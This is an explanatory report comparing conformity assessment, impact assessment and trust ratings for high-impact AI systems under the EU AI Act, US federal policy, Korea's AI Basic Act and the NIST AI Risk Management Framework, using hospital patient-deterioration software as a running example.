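# Assessing High-Impact AI Systems Before Deployment: Conformity Assessment, Impact Assessment and Trust Ratings Compared

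## What is assessed before a high-impact AI system is put to use?

A high-impact AI system is one that strongly influences decisions about people's health, safety, rights, money or access to services. Hospitals use such systems to monitor patients, banks to grant or refuse loans, schools to place students, and public agencies to decide on benefits. Mistakes in these settings are harmful and often hard to undo, so governments, buyers and the companies that make the systems increasingly assess them before anyone relies on them. These assessments differ in what they examine, who carries them out and what a good result means.

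Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that warns of patient deterioration. The software reads pulse, blood pressure, oxygen levels and laboratory results from the electronic record, computes a risk score every hour and alerts the ward nurse when the score passes a threshold. A single test report is unlikely to satisfy the hospital, the maker and the patients, because they have different questions. The hospital needs to know whether the alerts come early enough to act on, how many will be false, and whether the software works with its own patients and record-keeping. The maker needs to know which legal requirements apply and what it can truthfully claim about wards it has never seen. Patients may never hear of the software, but it matters to them whether it works for people of their age and with their illness, whether a nurse will still come if the score stays low, and whom they can ask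 when something goes wrong.

### Which systems count as high-impact

Laws and policies draw the line around these systems in different places, and the hospital's software can land on either side of it.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include judging creditworthiness, admitting students and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Medical-device law belongs to Annex I, so if that law requires a third party to assess the warning software, the software is high-risk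 however closely a nurse reviews its alerts.

Under US federal policy, whether an AI system is high-impact depends on the decision or action it informs rather than the type of product. The policy binds only federal agencies, so it applies to a Veterans Affairs hospital but not a private one. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and this has legal or other important consequences in areas such as civil rights, access to credit or education, government services, or health and safety. AI can meet this definition with or without human oversight. Agencies must presume that some uses, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, are high-impact unless an official documents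 that a particular use is not.

Human review can still affect whether a system counts as high-impact. For recruitment, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the federal personnel office (OPM), says that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. If the same reasoning holds on a hospital ward, a nurse who examines the patient and forms a separate judgement could take the alert software out of the high-impact class, while a nurse who just follows the alerts would keep it in. Nobody can be sure how nurses will use the software until it is running, so the decision about whether to assess it closely depends on a forecast.

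South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It defines high-impact AI as systems that operate in certain areas and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, according to CSET's 2025 translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The Act names ten of these areas, including health care, medical devices, hiring and loan assessment, public services and the assessment of school students, and the government can add others by decree. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)*, by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (2025), describes a two-step test in which a company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area, then weighs which rights are at stake and how much the system increases the risk to them.

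The National Assembly amended the Act shortly before it took effect, but the ten areas appear unchanged in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026). Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between late June and early August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), and one would add AI that strongly influences how workers are assigned and managed.

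The Science Ministry's guideline of January 2026 makes Korea's high-impact class much smaller than the statute suggests. Park reads it as largely excluding uses in which a person takes part in the decision. Health services count only where medical professionals cannot actively intervene, and medical devices only in the highest risk class. The ministry has said that few systems in use today qualify, apart from highly automated cars. Software that leaves the response to a nurse would probably fall outside the high-impact class, unless it is a medical device in the highest risk class. The software poses the same risk to patients in all three jurisdictions, so a system's absence from the legal class is weak evidence that it is harmless.

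Even within Korea, the boundary is unsettled. At a November 2026 seminar in Seoul, covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed cases where staff consult an AI score before deciding on a loan or a job applicant. Someone then has to establish how much the score influenced the decision, and Kang argued that the criteria for classifying such cases need to be clearer.

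### Who builds, who uses and who checks

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Barnes & Thornburg point out in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a deployer who modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations under the AI Act. This could apply to the hospital if its own staff rework the software.

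Korean law distinguishes businesses that develop and provide AI from businesses that offer products or services incorporating it. Cooley (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, warns that these categories do not correspond to the EU's provider and deployer. The ministry's guideline adds to the difference by treating a company that only uses AI in its own business as a "user" whom the law protects. Park illustrates this with a recruitment tool and names hospitals and patients as a parallel case. The roles for the warning software are as follows:

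| Party | Under the EU AI Act | Under Korea's Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the software | Provider, with duties | Development and utilisation business operator, with duties |
| Company that resells it unchanged | Distributor, with lighter duties | Utilisation business operator, with duties |
| Hospital | Deployer, with duties | User, whom the Act protects |
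| Patient | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, whom only the impact assessment protects |

The ministry chose this reading because counting every deployer would have put obligations on companies in every industry. Park objects that it protects hospitals, which can protect themselves in their contracts with providers, rather than patients, who have no contract. The reading also makes developers responsible for monitoring during use, though they typically have no contact with the people affected and no practical way to intervene on the ward. That seems the more serious problem for assessment, because developers know the least about the conditions of use.

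According to 김, Kang warned that a lender that builds its own AI model might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither kind of operator. Applicants might then never learn that AI had been used to assess them, which would make it harder to contest the result. Kang said the law's wording should rule out this argument, but did not say that the law exempts these lenders.

Assessors check whether a system is built to specification, which is called verification, and whether it is fit for its purpose, which is called validation. To verify the warning software, testers would confirm that it calculates the score correctly, refreshes it every hour and sends an alert whenever the score crosses the threshold. To validate it, they would confirm that the alerts identify patients who are about to deteriorate, in time to help them. Software can pass verification and fail validation.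 For example, if the specification sets the threshold so low that alerts arrive all night, the software may meet the specification, but nurses may learn to ignore it.

It also matters who carries out the assessment. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own system, which it knows best, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines the system. The hospital knows its wards, but it may not be able to look inside the product. Vought tells US agencies that lack access to a system's code, model or data to query the service and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both sides. It has no stake in the sale, although the provider often pays its fee and supplies much of its evidence, and it may never see the ward.

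Reviewers also differ in how independent they are. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who works inside the agency but took no part in developing the system. When the agency has bought the system, the review is still a customer's assessment, though a somewhat independent one.

### Three kinds of assessment

Conformity assessment checks whether a system meets stated requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which describes it as the "demonstration that specified requirements" for a product, process, system, person or body "are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. A pass is therefore only as informative as the requirements behind it. The hospital learns less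 from a pass if the requirement is suitable accuracy than if the software must catch eight in ten deteriorating patients at least six hours ahead. What a pass shows also depends on what was assessed, which can be a design, a set of data, a claim or a whole organisation. A certificate for the provider's management system is evidence about how the company works, and only indirectly about the software's alerts.

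An impact assessment examines who could be harmed by the use of a system, how, and what the people responsible will do about it. On the ward, this means considering whether the alerts would miss patients whose records are thin because they rarely see a doctor, or draw nurses away from patients with low scores. The answers depend on the setting, so the deployer is an obvious party to ask. US agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy high-impact AI, whereas Korean operators need only "endeavor" to do so and, as Park notes, face no fine if they do not.

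A trust rating condenses an assessment of how good or trustworthy a system is into a score, grade, label or certificate for outsiders. This is useful to a hospital manager who has a week to compare five products, but combining many qualities into one mark is difficult. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, find that ethical guidelines cover the whole of trustworthiness but offer no way to quantify it, while technical tools quantify only particular aspects. Self-assessment, which is common in the field, adds the subjectivity of whoever fills in the form. They propose linking requirements and their components in a network and calculating scores with algorithms like those that rank web pages. That may make the calculation less subjective, but someone still has to decide what goes into the network, and a consistent score can still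 be wrong about how a system performs on the ward.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Trust ratings in particular make it easy to confuse trust, which is an attitude people have toward a system, with what the system is like. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, starts from the common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it in this sense, because it has no goodwill. The review does not settle that argument, but notes that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust.

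A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does, because they form impressions from limited cues that need not reflect how the system performs. For example, many designers offer explanations of a system's output to make AI more trustworthy, but the evidence on whether these explanations increase trust is mixed. People's behaviour can also differ from their attitudes. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of both. A hospital that surveys its nurses about the software would learn something about their trust in it, but perhaps not much about whether they follow its alerts.

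Reliability means performing as intended, over time, in the conditions of use. A system can meet one part of this definition and fail another. The warning software may do well in the provider's tests but badly on a ward that records blood pressure half as often, or do well in its first year but worse after the laboratory changes its equipment. A trustworthy system has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Software that warned accurately for a decade would still not deserve trust if its provider had been quietly selling the patients' records.

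Predictive validity is the degree to which an assessment result predicts how a system will perform in use. When it is high, systems with better results also tend to work better in the hospital ward, bank or benefits office that uses them. Conformity assessments, impact assessments and trust ratings should all be judged on predictive validity, because the decision to use a system is made before there is evidence of how it performs there. A result that predicts nothing about performance gives a hospital no reason to expect a system's alerts to work.

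## How does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework organise the assessment?

A hospital that wants to know how the warning software will perform on its own wards has to decide what to measure, who should measure it and which results would be good enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, sets out a general method for organising this work in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework guides organisations of any size in any sector in identifying, measuring and handling the risks of an AI system. NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences.

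The framework is voluntary, so a private hospital can ignore it, though federal agencies have separate binding duties under the White House memorandum M-25-21. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST neither certifies systems against it nor appoints anyone to check them. Organisations that want a certificate need to use another standard, such as the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. Like such a certificate, a provider's statement that it follows the framework is evidence about the company more than about its software.

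### One system through the four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, with 72 subcategories between them. Each subcategory describes something the organisation should have in place, such as a written risk tolerance. NIST does not intend the subcategories as a checklist. Once an organisation has set up its governance, it can take the other functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map.

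Govern concerns the organisation more than the product. Before it looks at any particular software, the hospital sets a policy on who can approve an AI system, who answers for it and how to determine the risk it will accept. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for these decisions. It also asks for an inventory of AI systems and a plan for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. On the ward, the plan might be to go back to fixed rounds and paper charts. After this step, the hospital does not yet know whether the alerts work.

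In Map, the hospital describes the intended use, including who will read the alerts and what they will do about them. It also records what the software cannot do and what could happen if it misses a patient or raises a false alert. It estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, drawing on incident reports and experience with similar systems. It then writes down its risk tolerance, for example that the software must flag at least 80% of deteriorating patients six hours ahead, with no more than four false alerts per shift. The resulting document should be enough for a first decision on whether to continue. A hospital with too few night nurses to answer the alerts could sensibly stop here, before paying for any tests.

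In the Measure function, organisations test the system. NIST asks them to start with the most significant risks, to document any they cannot measure, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The hospital could run the software for three months, recording the alerts without showing them to nurses. Suppose 50 patients deteriorate in that time and the software flags 36 of them (72%) six hours ahead, with two false alerts per shift. NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty, which are important with so few patients. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from about 58% to 83%, so the software might still meet the 80% target. The hospital should finish this step with a test report that gives the data, the metrics, the results with their uncertainty, and the conditions to which the results may not extend.

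In Manage, the hospital decides what to do about the risks it has found. Suppose a lower alert threshold would have flagged 41 of the 50 patients, or 82%, but with six false alerts per shift. Neither setting meets both targets. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk. The hospital could mitigate it by having an experienced nurse screen the alerts, transfer it by making the provider pay for certain failures, avoid it by not buying the software, or accept more false alerts than it had planned. NIST also asks it to consider alternatives that do not involve AI, such as more frequent checks by nurses. If the hospital goes ahead, it should have a written decision, a list of the remaining risks, a monitoring plan and a way to switch the software off.

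### The characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and asks organisations to evaluate their systems for them in Measure. For the warning software, they come to roughly this:

| Characteristic | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The alerts identify patients who are about to deteriorate, and keep doing so throughout the software's life |
| Safe | The software does not endanger patients, even when it fails |
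| Secure and resilient | Outsiders cannot tamper with it, and it copes with events such as a network failure |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out what the software did, and someone answers for its mistakes |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can learn how the software arrives at a score and what the score means for a patient |
| Privacy-enhanced | The software protects patients' records and uses no more of them than it needs |
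| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The hospital looks for groups of patients whom the software serves badly, and acts on what it finds |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The other characteristics can conflict with it and with each other. A model that combines hundreds of measurements may catch more patients at risk than a score that a nurse can add up by hand, but the nurse may not be able to see why it raised an alert. Privacy can also reduce accuracy, especially where data are sparse. If the provider blurs details that could identify patients with a rare disease, the software may lose the information it needs to warn about them. Because this would affect one small group, it also raises a question of fairness.

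Testing can show how large a trade-off is, but NIST says testing cannot settle how to resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation has to choose and be able to justify its choice openly. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This is a good reason not to average the characteristics, since excellent security would not make up for alerts that miss most patients.

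### Testing in conditions like those of use

NIST calls the technical checking TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and it continues throughout a system's life. During design, testers check assumptions, such as whether nurses record blood pressure as often as the software needs. During development they check the model, and at deployment they check the whole system in place, including its connection to the hospital's records and users' experience of it. Once the software is running, they track errors and recalibrate it. NIST says the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it, which may be hard to arrange in a small hospital.

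NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. It therefore asks for test data that represent the expected conditions, and for evidence of performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". This is the part of the framework most relevant to predictive validity, but NIST does not define how similar the conditions have to be. Even the silent trial, which uses the right patients and records, can't show how nurses will respond to the alerts, because nobody sees them.

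A test result also needs something to compare it with. NIST calls this the human baseline and acknowledges that it is difficult to establish, because people and AI systems do the same task in different ways. The baseline could still change the hospital's decision, because the 36 patients the software flagged would look much less impressive if nurses had already spotted 34 of the 50 in time without any software.

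### What NIST found when it varied the test

NIST's ARIA pilot applied several kinds of test to the same systems, as described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications for three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around dietary restrictions, and planning trips. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. Keeping a plot twist secret, for example, represented protecting private or dangerous information.

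The pilot had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave the chatbots a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules. In field testing, people used them as they might in ordinary life. Trained annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) gives example results for three of the applications in the appendices to the pilot report. The scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk to validity and reliability:

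| Type of test | Trip planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different task. The differences within each column are more informative. The trip planner looked almost free of risk on the fixed prompts, but its risk score was more than three times as high with ordinary users. The meal planner did much worse on the fixed prompts than with users, possibly because its eight prompts were awkward, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs as raw as possible. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results, so a good result on one test did not cancel out a bad one on another.

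Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing, the television chatbot's risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on the annotators'. The meal planner scored 2.03 from users and 3.56 from annotators. Someone who just wants a recipe may miss problems that a trained reader would notice. In 111 (15%) of their 741 uncalibrated judgements about whether a chatbot had broken its rules, the annotators could not tell.

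This is good evidence that the choice of test can change the result, but it doesn't show which kind of test best predicts performance in use. Even the field tests took place in an environment NIST had set up, and NIST is still developing ways to express the uncertainty in the scores. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, though later versions may let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerances.

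Test results can also mislead because the enormous datasets used to train large models may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model trained on them scores better than it would on new material. On 27 July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform designed to avoid this problem. It keeps the test data out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and outside researchers can contribute datasets and tasks. Taking part is voluntary. The first three tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, test how well models that process both images and text can analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

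None of these tasks resembles monitoring patients on a ward. Even if NIST added one that did, keeping the test data secret would only prevent scores from being inflated by earlier exposure to that data. The hospital would still need to know whether the test patients were similar to its own.

### Same framework, opposite decisions

The hospital in the example might reasonably reject the software, because neither setting met both of its targets. A second hospital with the same test results but more night nurses might have set its limit at eight false alerts per shift, chosen the lower threshold and gone ahead. Both would have followed the framework, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It says organisations should stop when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, but otherwise leaves the decision to them, within any limits set by law. The main criticism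 of the framework is therefore that following it does little to determine whether a system should be deployed.

NIST replies that the framework is meant to be flexible, because acceptable risk depends on the setting and the framework has to work for organisations with very different resources. This argument is persuasive for thresholds. Six false alerts per shift may be a nuisance on a well-staffed ward but a danger on one where a single nurse looks after 30 patients.

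The reply is less convincing when organisations gather different amounts of evidence. NIST lets them choose which categories and subcategories to apply. A third hospital could write its policies, map the risks and then rely on the provider's brochure without testing the software on its own wards. It could still say that it uses the framework, although it would know far less about the software than the other two hospitals. Anyone who wants to know whether a system works should therefore ask for the records from the Measure function.

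NIST can narrow these differences through profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, on 7 April 2026. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, say that the profile will help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system. In one of their examples, someone watches a plant-monitoring system for changes in its surroundings that take it outside the conditions in which it was verified. The same check would suit the ward, where a new laboratory machine could take the system outside those conditions. The note describes aims and asks for comments, but sets no thresholds.

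NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would affect Govern, which has a category on workforce diversity, more than the testing provisions in Measure. NIST had apparently published no draft of the revised framework or the infrastructure profile by early December 2026.

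Version 1.0 offers no evidence that organisations which adopt the framework have fewer failures. NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check whether it had improved their handling of risk. NIST expects benefits such as better processes, clearer records and more capacity for testing, but does not list a lower failure rate among them. Comparing adopters fairly with other organisations would also be hard, because those that choose a voluntary framework were probably more careful already.

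## How does conformity assessment under the EU AI Act work?

Under the NIST framework, a hospital chooses what to test and which results are good enough, but the EU's AI Act makes some of those choices in law. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment against a list of requirements, sign a declaration that the system meets them, and attach the CE marking, which is also used on toys, lifts and medical devices.

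The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as school admissions and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). No provider has therefore had to complete the procedure under rules in force, and there is no record of how systems that passed later performed. For now, the procedure's predictive validity can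 be judged only from what providers must test and who checks the results.

A third date, 2 August 2030, applies only to systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. A benefits agency with a system from 2025 would have until then, while one that buys a system first released in 2029 would need it to comply from the start. A private employer could keep using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2025 indefinitely.

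### From classification to the technical file

The provider starts by classifying its own system. A system with a use listed in Annex III normally counts as high-risk, but the provider can conclude otherwise if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting benefit applications by date. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that claims the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need anyone's approval.

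The Omnibus narrowed the high-risk class for regulated products. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In an infusion pump, AI that suggests menu shortcuts would probably fall outside the class, while AI that detects a blocked line would stay in it.

A high-risk system must then meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Applied to the software that warns nurses of patient deterioration, they look roughly like this:

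| Article | What the provider must do | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance | Consider what happens when nurses start to ignore false alerts |
| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible | Include patients of the ages and with the illnesses the software will meet |
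| 11: technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance | Describe the data, the tests and their results |
| 12: record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Record each score and alert |
| 13: information for deployers | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Warn that accuracy falls if nurses take blood pressure less often |
| 14: human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let a nurse dismiss an alert |
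| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it | Keep working when laboratory results arrive late |

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider chooses metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Suppose the provider of the warning software decides that it must flag 65% of deteriorating patients six hours ahead. In testing it flags 72%, so the provider records a pass. The hospital that wanted 80% would reject the software on the same result. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

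Different high-risk systems need different thresholds because the harm from an error varies so much between, say, a recruitment tool and a heart monitor. Setting thresholds in advance also stops a provider from lowering its target after a disappointing test. The hospital still needs to know the target, and the Act requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage work on benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which might eventually make these figures easier to compare.

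Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI. These must cover data management, risk management, changes to the AI system, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. The effort can be proportionate to the company's size, but the level of protection must stay the same. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of this duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

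The technical documentation collects the evidence in one file, including descriptions of the system and its data, the test methods and the signed test reports. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The provider must finish the file before release, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Act does not give the hospital a right to see the file. A buyer who wants the full test reports, rather than the summary in the instructions, should ask for them in the contract.

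### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who assesses a system, based more on the type of system than on how dangerous the particular system is.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as education, recruitment, public benefits and policing | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance | Internal control if the provider has applied the relevant standards, otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
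| Regulated products, such as medical devices | The product's existing procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and it confirms that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. A company that sells software for ranking school applicants can do all of this without any outsider seeing the system.

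A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Under Annex VII, it reviews the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It gets access to the model only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways to check conformity. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for regulated products, and the provider can apply for an extension, which requires a reassessment.

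This is a much closer look than internal control, though the provider still produces most of the evidence.

The warning software would follow the third procedure if medical-device law requires an outside assessment. The provider goes through the usual medical-device assessment, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system. The notified body has the same powers to obtain data and run tests as under Annex VII. The provider can put the documentation for both laws in one technical file. If a system is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the product procedure takes priority.

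Two parts of this arrangement are still unfinished. Notified bodies that already assess products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Manufacturers may therefore have only a year between learning which requirements apply and having to meet them.

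After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. It then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so a buyer can tell whether an outside body was involved. The marking does not indicate how accurate the system is.

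Providers of most Annex III systems must also register themselves and their systems in the EU database before release, and public authorities must register their use of them. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. The duty does not cover regulated products, so a hospital would not necessarily find the warning software in the database.

A national authority can authorise the use of an Annex III system before its conformity assessment is finished, but only for a limited period and for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. For regulated products, only the exceptions in product law apply.

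### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act sets out what a provider must achieve but gives few details of how. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply those details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard in support of an EU law. If the result is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

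Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not use one has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity. That presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on event logs, for example, would not create a presumption that the warning software meets the Act's accuracy requirement.

By late October 2026, the Official Journal listed one standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it to Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 brought it into effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

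The standard changes little for a hospital because, like other management-system standards, it concerns the company more than the alerts. It supports Article 17, not the requirements for the system itself in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 does require procedures for managing risks, handling data and monitoring a system after release, but a company can have a procedure for managing data and still use data that don't represent the hospital's patients.

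It is unclear whether following EN 18286 creates a full presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. A recital in the European Commission's request for standards also ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. However, Article 40(2), as amended by the Omnibus, refers to standards that support a presumption for both sections. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore has a good argument that it complies with Article 17, but following the standard may not be enough to establish compliance.

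The standards that matter more for performance are late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. In October 2026, every standard for high-risk AI except EN 18286 was still in development, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. Once published, they may cover how to measure accuracy in more detail than how accurate a system needs to be.

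The delay affects which procedure providers can use. The provider of a face recognition system can do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, technical rules that the Commission may write if the standards don't arrive. Otherwise, it has to use a notified body. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers that follow standards avoid an outside assessment, but manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can now do so only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

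Article 42 provides one presumption that does not depend on a standard. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data reflecting the specific setting where it is meant to be used, the system is presumed to meet the requirement in Article 10(4) to take that setting into account. This part of the procedure is the closest to the hospital's own question, but its usefulness depends on how narrowly the provider describes the setting. Data from "European hospital wards" might fit the description without including any ward like the hospital's own.

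CEN and CENELEC, which develop the standards, are private organisations, but their choices will affect how authorities apply a law on safety and fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If a standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights, the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications instead, provided that no suitable standard is already in the Official Journal or expected there soon.

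### Can providers and paid assessors be trusted?

The procedure's most obvious weakness is that providers assess themselves. A company that wants to sell software for ranking school applicants sets the accuracy threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough. The same procedure covers many of the systems that can affect people most seriously, including non-biometric systems used in policing and asylum.

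The EU defends this approach partly on practical grounds. A recital in the 2024 Act states that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but less with the different risks of these systems, so it is appropriate to limit outside assessment at first. An inexperienced assessor might add cost and delay without finding many problems. Providers that breach their obligations also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can demand the technical file at any time. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these systems, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available.

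This is a reasonable case for starting with self-assessment, but it depends on authorities inspecting providers' technical files. A rejected school applicant is unlikely to know that the software made a mistake, so authorities may not learn from complaints where to look. Random inspections would give providers more reason to assess their systems honestly and give the Commission evidence on whether internal control works.

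Using a notified body creates a different conflict of interest. The provider pays for the assessment and can usually choose any notified body designated for its type of system, so a body known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. To limit this, the Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, bars them from selling consultancy that would compromise their judgement, and requires them to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. National authorities monitor them, and the Commission can suspend or withdraw a designation if a member state fails to act. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

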